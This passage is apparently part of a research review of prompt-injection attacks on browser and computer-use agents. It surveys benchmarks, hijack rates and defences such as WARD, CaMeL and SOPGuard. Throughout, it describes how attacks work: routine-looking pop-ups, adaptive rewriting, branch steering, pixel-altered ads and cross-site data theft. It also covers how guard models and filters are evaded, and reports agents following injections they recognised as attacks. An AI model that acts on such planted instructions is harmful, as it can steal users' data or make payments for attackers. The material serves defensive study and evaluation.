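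DeAction, which checks whether each action serves the user's task, resisted attacks best for browser-use agents. It also raised false alarms in 43 of 60 runs on harmless pages, so some of its protection came from blocking too much. For computer-use agents it raised only five false alarms in 60 runs, but adaptive attacks succeeded 88.3% of the time.

In the test, each pop-up had a single button and covered a still image of the website, so agents had few other ways to continue their task. This may have raised the rates, although real websites also use pop-ups that block the page.

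Zhang and colleagues then tested the pages that had worked on Qwen3-VL-8B, unchanged, against two other models. Averaged over the defences, the attacks succeeded against Gemma 4 12B in 84.1% of browser-use runs and 92.2% of computer-use runs, and against Muse Glimmer 30B in 94.7% and 83.9%. Because a detector inspects only the page, a page that evades it will often do so whichever model runs the agent. The results also show that models from three families click on this kind of pop-up, though none of these models is among the leading ones with low published hijack rates.

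### Explicit instructions in earlier tests

VPI-Bench (Cao et al., 2025) tested eight agents on imitations of five platforms, using attacks that state the malicious task openly in a pop-up, email or chat message. The attacks deceived computer-use agents up to 51% of the time and browser-use agents up to 100% of the time, in each case on the worst platform for that type of agent. Warnings in the agents' instructions had little effect. Agents were more likely to adopt a malicious task if it was related to the user's request.

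Zhang and colleagues ran VPI-Bench's pop-ups on their own browser-use agent. The agent tried to follow the attacker's instructions in 98.8% of runs but succeeded in only 35.1%. It usually failed because it could not edit or delete a file. WARD, SnapGuard and DeAction each reduced both rates to zero. These defences can stop a pop-up that openly asks for something harmful, but WARD had almost no effect on one that looked like a routine notice.

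WASP, another benchmark from 2025, places manually written instructions in user-generated content such as Reddit comments. According to Zhang and colleagues, it reports an intermediate success rate, judged by a language model from the agent's reasoning and actions, and an end-to-end rate based on the website's final state. The end-to-end rate is closer to AdaptiveVPI's compromise rate.

*RedTeamCUA* (Liao, Jones and colleagues, 2025) connects a simulated computer to copies of a forum, a chat service and a file-sharing site. Its 864 test cases pair each of nine ordinary tasks with each of 24 harmful goals, with four versions of each pair. The attacker can write only where an ordinary user could, such as in a forum comment. When agents started at the planted text, attacks succeeded 7.6% of the time against Operator, OpenAI's web agent, and 42.9% against Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Agents attempted the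 attacker's task in up to 92.5% of cases, so many attacks failed only because the agent lacked the skill to finish.

In a more realistic version, where agents had to navigate on their own from the start of the task, attacks succeeded 83% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and 50% against Opus 4.6. In Gray Swan's competition, only 1.1% of computer-use attempts had succeeded against Opus 4.5. The competition's concealment rule accounts for a small part of the gap between the two Opus 4.5 results.

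The choice of tasks probably explains much of the rest. Liao and colleagues chose tasks in which the user needs instructions from the web, such as installing unfamiliar software, and wrote attacks that fit those tasks. An agent can't ignore all the instructions it reads on such a task, because it needs some of them to finish.

### WARD and its retest

Cao, Chen and colleagues (2026), some of whom also worked on VPI-Bench, developed *WARD*, a guard model that inspects each page while the agent works. They trained it in three stages. It first learned from about 177,000 harmless and malicious examples, then from 21,000 more, half of which contained text meant to manipulate the guard itself. In the last stage, an attacking model rewrote each attack up to five times, a validator discarded any that were not realistic malicious injections, and WARD trained on the remaining attacks that it had failed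 to detect.

With WARD running beside the agent, no VPI-Bench attack succeeded. An adaptive attacker given ten tries per example succeeded on at most 5.62% of examples. Adaptive text attacks from a different benchmark succeeded in about 3% of cases. WARD flagged only about 0.25% of pages during ordinary web tasks, so it did not achieve these results by blocking everything.

Zhang and colleagues appear to be the only outsiders who have tested WARD harder since it came out in May. Their adaptive attacks succeeded 92% to 96% of the time, depending on the version of WARD and the type of agent. But their fixed pages had already succeeded in at least 87% of runs, so WARD failed mainly because the kind of attack was unfamiliar, not because the attacker adapted. Cao, Chen and colleagues' validator kept only attacks that it classified as malicious instructions, so it might have rejected a routine-looking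 sign-in prompt.

Zhang and colleagues then trained the larger version of WARD on their own attack pages. The fixed attacks no longer succeeded, but the guard's false alarm rate on legitimate pop-ups of the same design rose from 1.1% to 38.9% for computer-use agents and 76.7% for browser-use agents. A harmless pop-up and a malicious one can look the same and differ only in where the button leads, so a guard that judges by appearance has to allow both or block both.

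### Training on many versions of the same attack

Developers also train their models on the attacks that automated attackers find. Zorz (2026) reported in a news article, *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, that a larger collection of attacks can produce an agent that is easier to hijack. The underlying study, *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), used only text attacks.

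He and colleagues ran two existing attack tools against a small model, Qwen3-4B, on 560 practice tasks. PISmith succeeded on 69% of the tasks and collected 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33% and collected 4,282. They then trained copies of the model on each collection and repeated the process with Llama 3.1 8B. They tested every copy on 40 new tasks with three new attacks. The table shows how many tasks the most successful of the three attacks hijacked. PIPETTE is a third tool, which they designed to find more varied attacks.

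| Model and training method | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 of 40 | 19 of 40 | 8 of 40 |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation of safe behaviour | 6 of 40 | 5 of 40 | 1 of 40 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reinforcement learning | 10 of 40 | 11 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, imitation of safe behaviour | 6 of 40 | 8 of 40 | 2 of 40 |

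The agent trained on PISmith's larger collection of attacks was weaker than the one trained on RL-Hammer's in three of the four comparisons. Both agents were trained on attacks, so this does not show that training on PISmith's was worse than no training. The gap was more than two tasks only in the first comparison, and with 40 tasks even that gap could be partly due to chance.

The likely reason is that both tools kept reusing a few tricks. Each has a rule that encourages variety, but the rules measure differences in wording, and a tool can satisfy them by rephrasing the same trick. PIPETTE instead sorts successful attacks by strategy and gives the attacker an extra reward:

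reward = S × (1 − E)

S is 1 if the attack works and 0 if it fails. E, which ranges from 0 to 1, measures how fully the strategies found so far explain the new attack. A working attack earns 0.1 if those strategies explain 90% of it, and 1 if its strategy is completely new.

On both models, PIPETTE's collection was the largest of the three and produced the most robust agents, so a large collection is not harmful in itself. But He and colleagues do not claim that lack of variety is the only cause of the differences. *ToolHazard* (2026) is evidence that a few strategies can be enough. In that study, training on three attack strategies cut the attacks' success rate from 37.2% to 26.9%, and training on all six cut it only slightly further, to 25.5%.

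He and colleagues also tested their complete training method against attackers with about 250 attempts per task. The share of tasks hijacked fell from 92.5% to 10% on GPT-OSS-20B and from 70% to 5% on Qwen3.6-27B. The attacking model had only 4 billion weights, and the attacks had no instructions specific to PIPETTE, so a stronger attacker might do better.

### Adaptive attacks on leading models

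*BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a test from October 2026, includes some of the models that appear in developers' reports. Researchers from two universities and the AI company Perplexity collected prompt injections from web pages that a working browser agent had read. They chose 1,024 tasks and tried each original injection on seven models. If an injection failed, other models rewrote it using feedback from the agent, for up to 64 attempts in total.

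The rates below are per scenario. The last two columns split the results of the adapted attacks by the attacker's goal, which was either to alter the agent's answer or to change something outside it, such as a file or a message.

| Model | Original attack | Adapted attack | Adapted, answer only | Adapted, outside change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.1% | 30.7% | 40.6% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.5% | 65.2% | 81.4% | 28.5% |
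| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.6% | 78.8% | 86.0% | 59.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.9% | 92.9% | 96.9% | 83.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.0% | 93.6% | 98.0% | 82.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.9% | 95.0% | 96.9% | 90.0% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.6% | 95.4% | 97.0% | 91.4% |

A model's results against the original attacks barely predicted its results against adapted ones. The original attacks succeeded at nearly the same rate against GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2, but adapted attacks that changed something outside the answer succeeded about three times as often against Kimi K2 as against GPT-5.5.

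Models sometimes followed injections even when they could recognize them as attacks. In a separate test, Chen and colleagues asked models to flag pages that contained an injection. In about three-quarters of the cases where a model followed an injection during a task, it flagged the same page as an attack in the separate test.

### How low and high rates can both be true

The choice of model accounts for part of the gap. Zhang and colleagues' pages hijacked a small open model about nine times out of ten without any adaptation by the attacker. In Chen and colleagues' test, which gave every model the same tasks and number of attempts, adaptive attacks succeeded between 30.7% and 95.4% of the time, depending on the model. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) also cites a finding that optimization-based attacks work less well on larger, more recent models.

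The definition of success can matter just as much. In AdaptiveVPI, a compromise can be a single click that requests a file, or any text typed into a fake sign-in form. Either could lead to serious harm, but both are easier to reverse than a completed payment. Against Sonnet 5, adapted attacks were five times as likely to alter the agent's answer as to change anything outside it.

When only those outside changes are counted, independent researchers' results are much closer to Anthropic's published results. Chen and colleagues' rates within 64 attempts were 7.9% for Sonnet 5 and 28.5% for GPT-5.5. On the July version of Gray Swan's benchmark, the rates within 15 attempts were 5.9% and 20.8% for the same two models. The tasks and attacks differed, so the close match may be partly luck, but the two sets of results are consistent.

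Attackers also differ in strength and in which models they were trained against. In coding tests, a stronger version of Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, hijacked Claude Opus 5 in most attempts, where an earlier version had rarely succeeded. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) warns that comparisons with other companies' models are less reliable because Shade was trained against Claude models.

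Safeguards explain little of the gap between 92% and 0.07%, because every adaptive attack in AdaptiveVPI faced an added defence, whereas Anthropic's 0.07% is for a model without its safeguards against prompt injection. Safeguards may explain more in tests of commercial agents, where outsiders often cannot tell which ones are running.

One experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers would take AdaptiveVPI's 180 computer-use pages and add an irreversible act, such as a payment from a simulated account, as a further level of attack success. They would test Qwen3-VL-8B and a leading model against fixed and adapted attacks, with the same safeguards off and on, for a total of eight combinations. The same strong attacker would adapt its attacks separately to each model and safeguard setting. With three runs per page, the experiment would need 4,320 final runs and at most 7,200 attempts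 by the attacker.

Each explanation predicts a different pattern:

- If the model matters most, the leading model will resist even adapted attacks with the safeguards off.
- If the attacker matters most, both models will have low rates against fixed attacks and high rates against adapted ones.
- If the definition matters most, agents will often reach the attacker's page but rarely make the payment.
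- If safeguards matter most, rates will be high without them and low with them.

Chen and colleagues have already compared fixed and adapted attacks on several models, with two kinds of goal. The main comparison still missing is between results with safeguards on and off. This would need a leading developer's help because outsiders cannot switch off the safeguards inside a commercial agent.

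## Safeguards that do not depend on a robust model

An agent can be safe even if attackers can fool its model, as long as something outside the model prevents the harm. Developers can add a learned filter, which is another model that looks for attacks, but attackers may be able to fool the filter too. Or they can add a structural limit, which is ordinary software that restricts what the agent can do. For example, if the software lets the agent pay only the user's saved payees, an attacker who fools the model still can't make the agent pay anyone else.

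### Filters on incoming content and outgoing actions

Anthropic's prompt injection probes inspect each tool result, such as a web page, before the model acts on it, and flag anything that looks like a planted instruction. According to *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use*, Anthropic's filters look for hidden text, manipulated images and deceptive buttons, among other things. In some products, a setting called auto mode adds a classifier that checks the agent's tool calls and blocks those that look dangerous.

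The system card for Claude Opus 5 compares results with and without these filters. The browser test used both filters, while the other two tests used only the probes. All rates below are for models with extended thinking.

| Test | Model | Success per attempt, without filters | Success per attempt, with filters | Scenarios hijacked, without filters | Scenarios hijacked, with filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
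| Browser use | Opus 5 | 3.70% | 0% | 11 of 129 | 0 of 129 |
| Browser use | Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 0.08% | 81 of 129 | 1 of 129 |
| Coding | Opus 5 | 0.56% | 0.18% | 13 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Coding | Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 2.09% | 23 of 40 | 15 of 40 |
| Computer use | Opus 5 | 0.54% | 0.25% | 1 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
| Computer use | Opus 4.8 | 7.14% | 5.11% | 7 of 14 | 8 of 14 |

The browser results are by far the best, but zero hijacks in 129 scenarios does not prove that Opus 5 is immune. If attackers could hijack it in 2.3% of such scenarios, a test of this size would still produce no hijacks about 5% of the time.

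In computer use, the probes halved the attack success rate per attempt against Opus 5, but the same number of scenarios stayed vulnerable. Anthropic did not report a computer-use test with the action classifier, so nobody outside the company knows how well the two filters would work together there.

### Do the two filters fail independently?

Anthropic argues that the two filters fail independently because one checks incoming data and the other checks outgoing actions. An attack has to get past both, but their failures are independent only if attacks that get past the probes are no more likely than others to get past the classifier. If the probes miss 30% of attacks and the classifier misses 10%, independent filters would together miss 3%. If the same attacks tend to fool both, they could together miss up to 10%.

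Checking this requires measuring attack success with no filters, with the probes alone, with the classifier alone, and with both. The browser test measured only the first and last. Against Opus 4.8, about 406 of 1,290 attempts succeeded without filters and one succeeded with them, so the pair let through about one in 400 of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. In the coding test, the probes alone let through about 30% of the attacks on the same model. If they did equally well in the browser and the filters were independent, the classifier must have missed less than 1%. The classifier may therefore account for most of the reduction in successful attacks.

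Some attacks could easily get past both filters. Zhang and colleagues' pop-ups looked like routine notices, and the agent only had to click a button. The probes could miss such an attack if the page contained no suspicious text, and the classifier could allow the click because it looked ordinary. An attacker who knew about both filters would look for such cases. Anthropic does not report whether the attackers in its browser test could practise against the filters.

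Filters also raise false alarms. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested five detectors on 100 malicious and 100 harmless pages from each of five kinds of website. No detector had both few misses and few false alarms. WARD missed at most 2% of the malicious pages but flagged 26% to 47% of the harmless ones, depending on the kind of website. Its developers had measured a false alarm rate of about 0.25%. BrowseSafe missed 41% to 64% of the malicious pages.

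### A simple firewall and stronger attacks

In network security, a firewall checks the traffic that enters and leaves a system. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to agents, using two language-model filters. Before the agent calls a tool, the Minimizer removes private information the tool doesn't need. The Sanitizer then rewrites the tool's output, leaving out anything that looks like an attack.

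With GPT-4o as the agent, the Sanitizer reduced attack success to zero or nearly zero on three of four public benchmarks. On AgentDojo, attack success fell from 57.7% to 0%, but the share of tasks the agent completed when it was not under attack also fell, from 83.0% to 74.1%. Adding the Minimizer lowered task completion further, to 58.4%, because it sometimes removed information the agent needed.

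Bhagwatkar and colleagues took these scores as a sign that the benchmarks were too easy. They then attacked the Sanitizer in three stages on AgentDojo's messaging scenarios, moving to the next stage only if the previous one had failed. AgentDojo's own attacks never succeeded. Attacks disguised as harmless background information succeeded in 12.5% of scenarios, and an adaptive attacker with ten rounds of refinement succeeded in another 17.5%, for a total of 30%. PromptArmor, a filter with a published attack success rate of 0.47% on AgentDojo, failed in 75.5% of scenarios.

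The benchmarks also had faults that made agents look worse than they were. In some AgentDojo tasks, the planted instructions replaced information that the agent needed, such as the amount of a bill, so no agent could finish the task. Agent Security Bench forced the attacker's tools into the agent's selection and then counted their use as a successful attack. When the agent could choose its own tools, the attack success rate fell from 73.6% to 9.25%. An agent could also get a perfect usefulness score on that benchmark by calling every available tool.

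### How CaMeL separates planning from untrusted data

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed dividing an assistant's work between two models. Google DeepMind's CaMeL (2025) builds on this idea. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, welcomed it as a break from years of "alarmingly little progress". TechSpot describes its main parts, which can be illustrated with a user who asks an agent to pay the bill in a plumber's latest email:

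1. A planning model reads only the user's request. It writes a short program that fetches the email, extracts the amount and account number, and makes the payment.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and fetches the email. The planning model never sees the email's text.
3. A quarantined model reads the email and returns the amount and account number. It has no tools or memory, so it cannot act on instructions in the email.
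4. The interpreter records that both values came from an untrusted source.
5. Before making the payment, the interpreter checks it against a policy. If the account number came from an email and is not among the user's saved payees, the interpreter can block the payment or ask the user.

If the email contains an instruction to forward the user's messages, the agent won't forward them, because the program has no step for doing so. But the program does include making a payment, so an attacker who changes the account number could still redirect the payment unless the policy check blocks it.

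Tests in *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) show how much CaMeL depends on these policy checks. With the checks off, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded on the model MiMo-v2.5. No attack succeeded once they were on, but the agent completed far fewer tasks.

Turning off the checks also exposed a gap in the separation itself. When a user asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely, the planning model wrote a loop that carried out any instructions in the file, which let the attacker choose the agent's actions.

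### The cost in completed tasks

According to published figures that Bhagwatkar and colleagues cite, a GPT-4o agent with CaMeL completed 53.6% of AgentDojo tasks when not under attack. Their own GPT-4o agent completed 83.0% without a defence. CaMeL also used almost three times as many tokens. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) gives a higher completion rate for CaMeL, 77%, so CaMeL's effect on task completion probably depends heavily on the model that writes the plan.

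Simpler limits can interfere less with an agent's normal tasks. Progent, which checks each tool call against a set of rules, cut attack success on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0% in an evaluation cited in *Where Agent Defenses Fail*. Without attacks, the agent's completion rate fell only from 79.4% to 76.3%. But these results cover only AgentDojo's fixed attacks, and an adaptive attacker could look for harmful actions that the rules allow.

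*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, a paper that Willison (2025) summarizes, proposes patterns that deliberately prevent an agent from solving arbitrary tasks. For example, a customer-service agent could choose from a short list of actions but never read the results, so text in those results could not redirect it. A developer could also give an agent that summarizes strangers' documents no way to send messages. These limits suit a company that needs an agent for one job better than they suit a user who wants a general assistant.

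### Why screenshots make separation harder

CaMeL works well with tools whose effects are clear. A command to send an email specifies the recipient and the text, and software can check both. A computer-use agent clicks at a position on the screen, and the same click might log in, delete a file or open a malicious site. Software can't apply a rule about payments unless it can identify which clicks make a payment.

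A computer-use agent normally looks at the screen before each step, but the screen is untrusted content, which CaMeL keeps away from the planning model. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) therefore had the planning model write out in advance what to do in each situation the agent might encounter. As the plan runs, a quarantined vision-language model describes the screen. A language model checks the description against an expected condition, such as whether a cookie banner is visible, and the interpreter follows the matching branch.

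These plans averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with five and four for AgentDojo plans, and about half of each plan consisted of fallbacks that a given run never used.

Foerster and colleagues tested the design on OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks in ordinary desktop programs. Of the 109 tasks that an unprotected agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed, the protected agent completed 28.4% on the first attempt. When it could try five plans per task, at least one plan worked for 56.9%. The higher figure is useful only if someone can pick out the working plan before the others do any damage, such as booking duplicate flights.

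The unprotected agent would probably also fail some of those 109 tasks on a second run, so the design reduces performance somewhat less than these figures suggest. The reduction may also shrink as planning models improve. On a set of 60 tasks, a small open model operated the computer almost as well as Claude Sonnet 4.5, because the planning model did most of the difficult work. GPT-5 was the best of nine planning models, producing successful plans for 12 of 17 tasks, but all nine date from 2025.

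### Seven agentic browsers and the same-origin policy

Web browsers already have a structural limit, the same-origin policy, which stops one website's content from reading or changing another's. A malicious page therefore cannot read the bank account open in the next tab. An AI agent built into the browser may be able to read both pages and type into either, which would give an attacker a way around the policy.

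In *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) tested seven browsers with built-in agents in January and February 2026. They made test pages that embedded content from another website and asked each agent what it could see and do. ChatGPT Atlas has two rows in the table because it behaved differently in Agent Mode.

| Browser agent | Reads embedded content from other sites? | Reads tabs from other sites? | Types into pages when the user asks? |
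|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas, Agent Mode | Yes | No | Yes |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | With permission | Yes |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | With permission | Yes |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | No | Yes, except passwords |
| ChatGPT Atlas, ordinary mode | No | Through chat memory | After permission to switch modes |
| Brave Leo AI | No | With permission | No |
| Edge with Copilot | No | Yes | No |
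| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No |

An agent that can read another site's content and type into a page can steal data. Roesner and Kohlbrenner showed this with Atlas in Agent Mode, which copied embedded content from one site into a form on another. In the reverse attack, an embedded frame, such as an advertisement, stole data from the page around it. OpenAI declined their report because it did not include an end-to-end prompt injection.

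Chrome, Claude for Chrome and Comet had the same combination of abilities but refused a simple instruction on a test page. Roesner and Kohlbrenner were not trying to develop sophisticated injections, and they warn that a better one might work. In these browsers, the barrier between websites, once a structural limit, is now only as strong as the agent's resistance to prompt injection.

Some agents had other risky abilities. Atlas in Agent Mode and Claude for Chrome could read passwords that appeared on the screen as dots. Claude for Chrome could also run its own code inside any page, and Roesner and Kohlbrenner particularly caution users against it. Firefox was the most restrictive, which made it safer but much less useful. Its agent received only the text of the main page, and only after the user clicked a button to request a summary.

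These results describe the browsers as of early 2026, and developers may have changed them since. Limiting an agent's access does not require a better model. The main recommendation in *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026), from the security firm Trail of Bits, was to extend the same-origin policy to agents.

Wang and colleagues built such an extension, called SOPGuard, for an open-source browser. Without it, simple instructions planted by attackers made an agent running on GPT-5.4 copy private data between sites in 3% to 100% of runs, depending on the pair of sites. SOPGuard labels everything the agent reads with the site it came from. If the agent then tries to write data from one site into another, SOPGuard pauses and asks the user.

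In Wang and colleagues' main tests, SOPGuard reduced the rate of unauthorized transfers to zero. Tasks took 2% to 6% longer, and the agent completed about as many as before. But SOPGuard relies on the agent's own model to work out which sources a summary or calculation drew on, so it is not purely structural. Attacks that also targeted this labelling succeeded slightly more often, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that stronger attacks may be possible.

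### Asking the user to confirm

CaMeL and SOPGuard can both ask the user about a doubtful action. SOPGuard's score of zero does not measure how well this works, because Wang and colleagues count any transfer the user approves as authorized, even a theft approved by mistake.

People are an unreliable safeguard. Roesner and Kohlbrenner cite earlier research in which users often failed to notice or act on security warnings, and frequent requests made them less careful. A request for confirmation works best if it is rare and contains something the user can check, such as the recipient and amount of a payment. A user asked to approve a click at a certain position has almost nothing to judge.

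The UW Security and Privacy Research Lab lists a May 2026 study that found conventional permission systems inadequate for agents. The researchers proposed a machine-learning model that predicts which requests a user would approve. Using it to interrupt users less often might keep them alert, but attackers could try to fool the model.

### False information within permitted actions

A structural limit can stop an agent from taking forbidden actions, but it cannot verify whether the information behind a permitted action is true. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) presents TACIT, a design that blocked every AgentDojo injection except one. In that case, the user asked the agent to book a hotel, and the attacker had planted a recommendation for a different hotel in the reviews. The agent booked the right hotel but quoted the reviews, including the planted recommendation. AgentDojo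 counted this as a successful attack, although TACIT's policy allowed the agent to show the user public reviews.

CaMeL and a third design, FIDES, had trouble with the same kind of case. *The LLMbda Calculus* interprets these remaining failures as a limit of any defence that tracks where information flows. In the hotel example, the user can still ignore the recommendation, but an agent that had to choose the hotel itself might have booked the wrong one without breaking any rule.

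False information can also cause harm long after the agent has read it. Roesner and Kohlbrenner describe an attack that doesn't need a planted instruction, in which a fake banking site gives a false telephone number. The agent may recognize the site as a fraud, but the number stays in its chat history. If the user later asks for the bank's number, the agent may give the false one.

In the computer-use version of CaMeL, an attacker can send the agent down the wrong branch of its plan by misleading the model that reads the screen. Foerster and colleagues call this Branch Steering. In one test, they put a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement. The plan already had a step for dismissing cookie notices, so the agent clicked the advertisement and went to the attacker's site. Comparing the screenshot with the page's code stopped only some versions of this attack.

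Altering an advertisement's pixels also made the vision-language model return a click position chosen by the attacker. This attack got past a check by a second, independent model, even though the check was strict enough to raise many false alarms. Separating planning from perception therefore does not remove the need for robust vision.

Tasks that require online instructions, such as installing unfamiliar software, are also a problem because a planning model that can't read the instructions won't know the steps. If the agent is allowed to follow them, an attacker who edits them can choose some of the agent's actions.

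### How structural limits change the forecast

The chance that an attempt causes harm is

h × p

where h is the chance that the attack hijacks the model and p is the chance that a hijacked agent can then carry out the harmful action. Forecasts from the classifier record concern only h, but a developer can lower p immediately. If h is 10% and a limit blocks 95% of the harmful actions an attacker might want, the chance of harm falls to 0.5%. Achieving the same reduction by improving the model alone would take more than four halvings of h.

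Learned filters can also lower p, but the reduction may not last. On AgentDojo, the Sanitizer stopped every attack until Bhagwatkar and colleagues used stronger ones. In contrast, rewording an attack cannot add a forwarding step to a CaMeL plan. Forecasters can therefore give more weight to a structural limit, if its rules cover the harm in question and its software works correctly.

Developers can already deploy agents for tasks with predictable steps and clear tools, such as sorting invoices or updating a calendar, without waiting for a robust model. General computer use is further away, since the protected design completed fewer than a third of the tasks that the unprotected agent completed. Progress on general computer use depends largely on planning ability, which may improve much faster than robustness has.

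Structural limits will help research and shopping agents less, because much of the harm comes from bad answers. Chen and colleagues' adapted attacks altered Claude Sonnet 5's answers far more often than they made it change a file or send a message. Structural limits could make those actions even rarer but would do little to prevent altered answers.

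## What hijack rate would be low enough for deployment

The hijack rate low enough for deployment depends on how much harm a hijacked agent could do and how many attacks it will meet. A wrong purchase under a $50 limit is a nuisance, but a transfer out of a savings account could be a disaster. A published rate per attempt also doesn't show how often attackers succeed when they keep trying.

### From one attempt to many

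If every attempt has the same independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

(1 − p)ⁿ is the chance that all n attempts fail. The table compares this formula with measured rates for two Claude models. The tool-use rates come from The Decoder, the coding rates from Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.5, and the computer-use rates from VentureBeat.

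| Test | Success in one attempt | Number of attempts | Formula predicts | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, tool use | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5, tool use | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63.0% |
| Opus 4.5, coding, with extended thinking | 0.3% | 200 | 45% | 10.0% |
| Opus 4.5, coding, without extended thinking | 0.7% | 200 | 75% | 17.5% |
| Opus 4.6, computer use | 17.8% | 200 | Over 99.9% | 78.6% |

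The formula is nearly right for ten attempts but greatly overestimates the success rate for 100 or 200, because p is an average over scenarios that differ in difficulty. Suppose each attempt against Opus 4.5 has a 7.5% chance of working in 63% of the tool-use scenarios and no chance in the others. The average success rate is then 4.7% for one attempt, 34% for ten and 63% for 100, all within a percentage point of the measured rates.

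*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) describes the same pattern in mathematics problems and jailbreaks. The simple formula held for each problem, but the average over all problems rose much more slowly.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, let difficulty vary smoothly instead of dividing scenarios into two groups. Their estimate for a large number of attempts N, based on a smaller number n, is

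A(N) = 1 − (1 − A(n)) · (n / N)^α

A is the share of scenarios with at least one success. When many scenarios are very hard to attack, the exponent α is small and the rate climbs slowly. In tests on jailbreaks, 100 attempts per request were enough to predict the success rate after 1,000 attempts with an average error of less than two percentage points, compared with 12 points for a simpler method.

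For Opus 4.5, the rates at 10 and 100 attempts imply an α of about 0.25. With that α, the formula predicts a rate of 79% after 1,000 attempts, while the two-group model predicts that the rate will stay at 63%. The published figures are not enough to tell which is right, because the scenarios in which all 100 attempts failed could be immune or just very hard to hijack.

Because scenarios differ in difficulty, an attacker who keeps failing on one would do better to try another. In the two-group model, 30 failures in a row reduce the chance that a scenario is vulnerable from 63% to 14%. An attacker who plants text on a public page tries many scenarios without extra effort, because agents with many different tasks will read it.

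### What zero successes prove

If p is the true success rate, the chance of seeing no successes in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Opus 5 had no hijacks in 129 browser scenarios, so the upper bound is 3/129, or about 2.3% of scenarios. Attackers made ten attempts in each scenario, but attempts in the same scenario tend to succeed or fail together, so they are not independent trials. Dividing 3 by all 1,290 attempts would therefore give a misleadingly low bound of 0.23%.

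The bound also covers only attacks like those in the test. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that Gray Swan's automated attacker never hijacked Opus 4.5 on computer use with extended thinking, even with 200 attempts per scenario, and said it would develop stronger attacks. Three months later, attackers hijacked the next model, Opus 4.6, in 17.8% of computer-use attempts. The model may have been weaker, the attacks stronger, or both, but the earlier result gave no reason to expect such a high rate.

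A public challenge in 2026 produced a much longer run of failed attacks. The software developer Fernando Irarrázaval gave an AI assistant an email address and invited people to make it reveal a secret file. The assistant ran on Opus 4.6, and about 15 lines of instructions told it never to reveal credentials or carry out commands from emails. Willison (2026) reported in *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* that about 6,000 attempts had failed. By the rule of three, the success rate for such emails is probably below 0.05%.

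That bound assumes 6,000 independent attempts. In *What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News*, Irarrázaval (2026) wrote that the first 4,000 emails came from 1,600 senders, one of whom sent 20 variations in four minutes. Counting each sender as one attempt would raise the bound for those emails to 0.19%.

The conditions also favoured the assistant. After a few hundred attacks, it began to skip emails that looked like prompt injections. Around the 500th email, it wrote in its memory that the volume suggested a security exercise. Most people sent only one message, and Irarrázaval thinks a patient attacker who exchanged 20 emails with the assistant would be more dangerous.

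Willison took the result as a sign that developers' training against prompt injection is working. He still advised against deploying any system in which an injection could cause irreversible damage, because a more sophisticated attacker might succeed where 6,000 attempts had failed. In the computer-use result, attackers often hijacked the same model through a screen, which supports his caution.

### How often agents meet attacks

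A hijack rate matters only when an agent encounters an attack. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 archive for almost 4,000 phrases typical of prompt injections. A review of the matches confirmed planted instructions on 9,676 pages, or about one in 124,000.

Few of these were attempts to steal from users. Many website owners wanted to protect their content, expose bots or make automated scrapers produce nonsense. In a slightly larger collection, 141 pages contained harmful computer commands and ten tried to obtain secrets or hidden instructions. Even if all of those pages had come from the main archive, they would be about one in eight million of its pages.

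These figures are lower bounds because the search could not detect instructions inside images, which matter most for agents that read screens. It also missed disguised wording, pages behind logins and sites that show an attack only to AI agents. Shopping and job-listing sites had elevated rates, even among some of the more popular ones, while banking sites had fairly low rates.

Khodayari and colleagues then asked 13 models to summarize pages containing 100 of the injections. Closed models followed the planted instruction in 0.6% of trials and small open models in 4.2%. Most injections on the web are therefore weak as well as rare, although a summarization test doesn't measure how an agent with tools would behave.

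Both could change quickly. Google scanned several versions of the same public archive and found that malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. At that pace, they would triple in a year. Most were still crude, but Google expects attacks to become more common and more sophisticated as agents become more valuable targets.

Attackers can also make agents more likely to find their pages. Mascellino (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, described two live campaigns that the security firm Zscaler had discovered. The attackers raised their sites' search rankings so that agents looking for a particular product or piece of software would find them. One site posed as software documentation and told agents to buy a $3 licence key. When Zscaler tested 26 models on the site, four made the payment.

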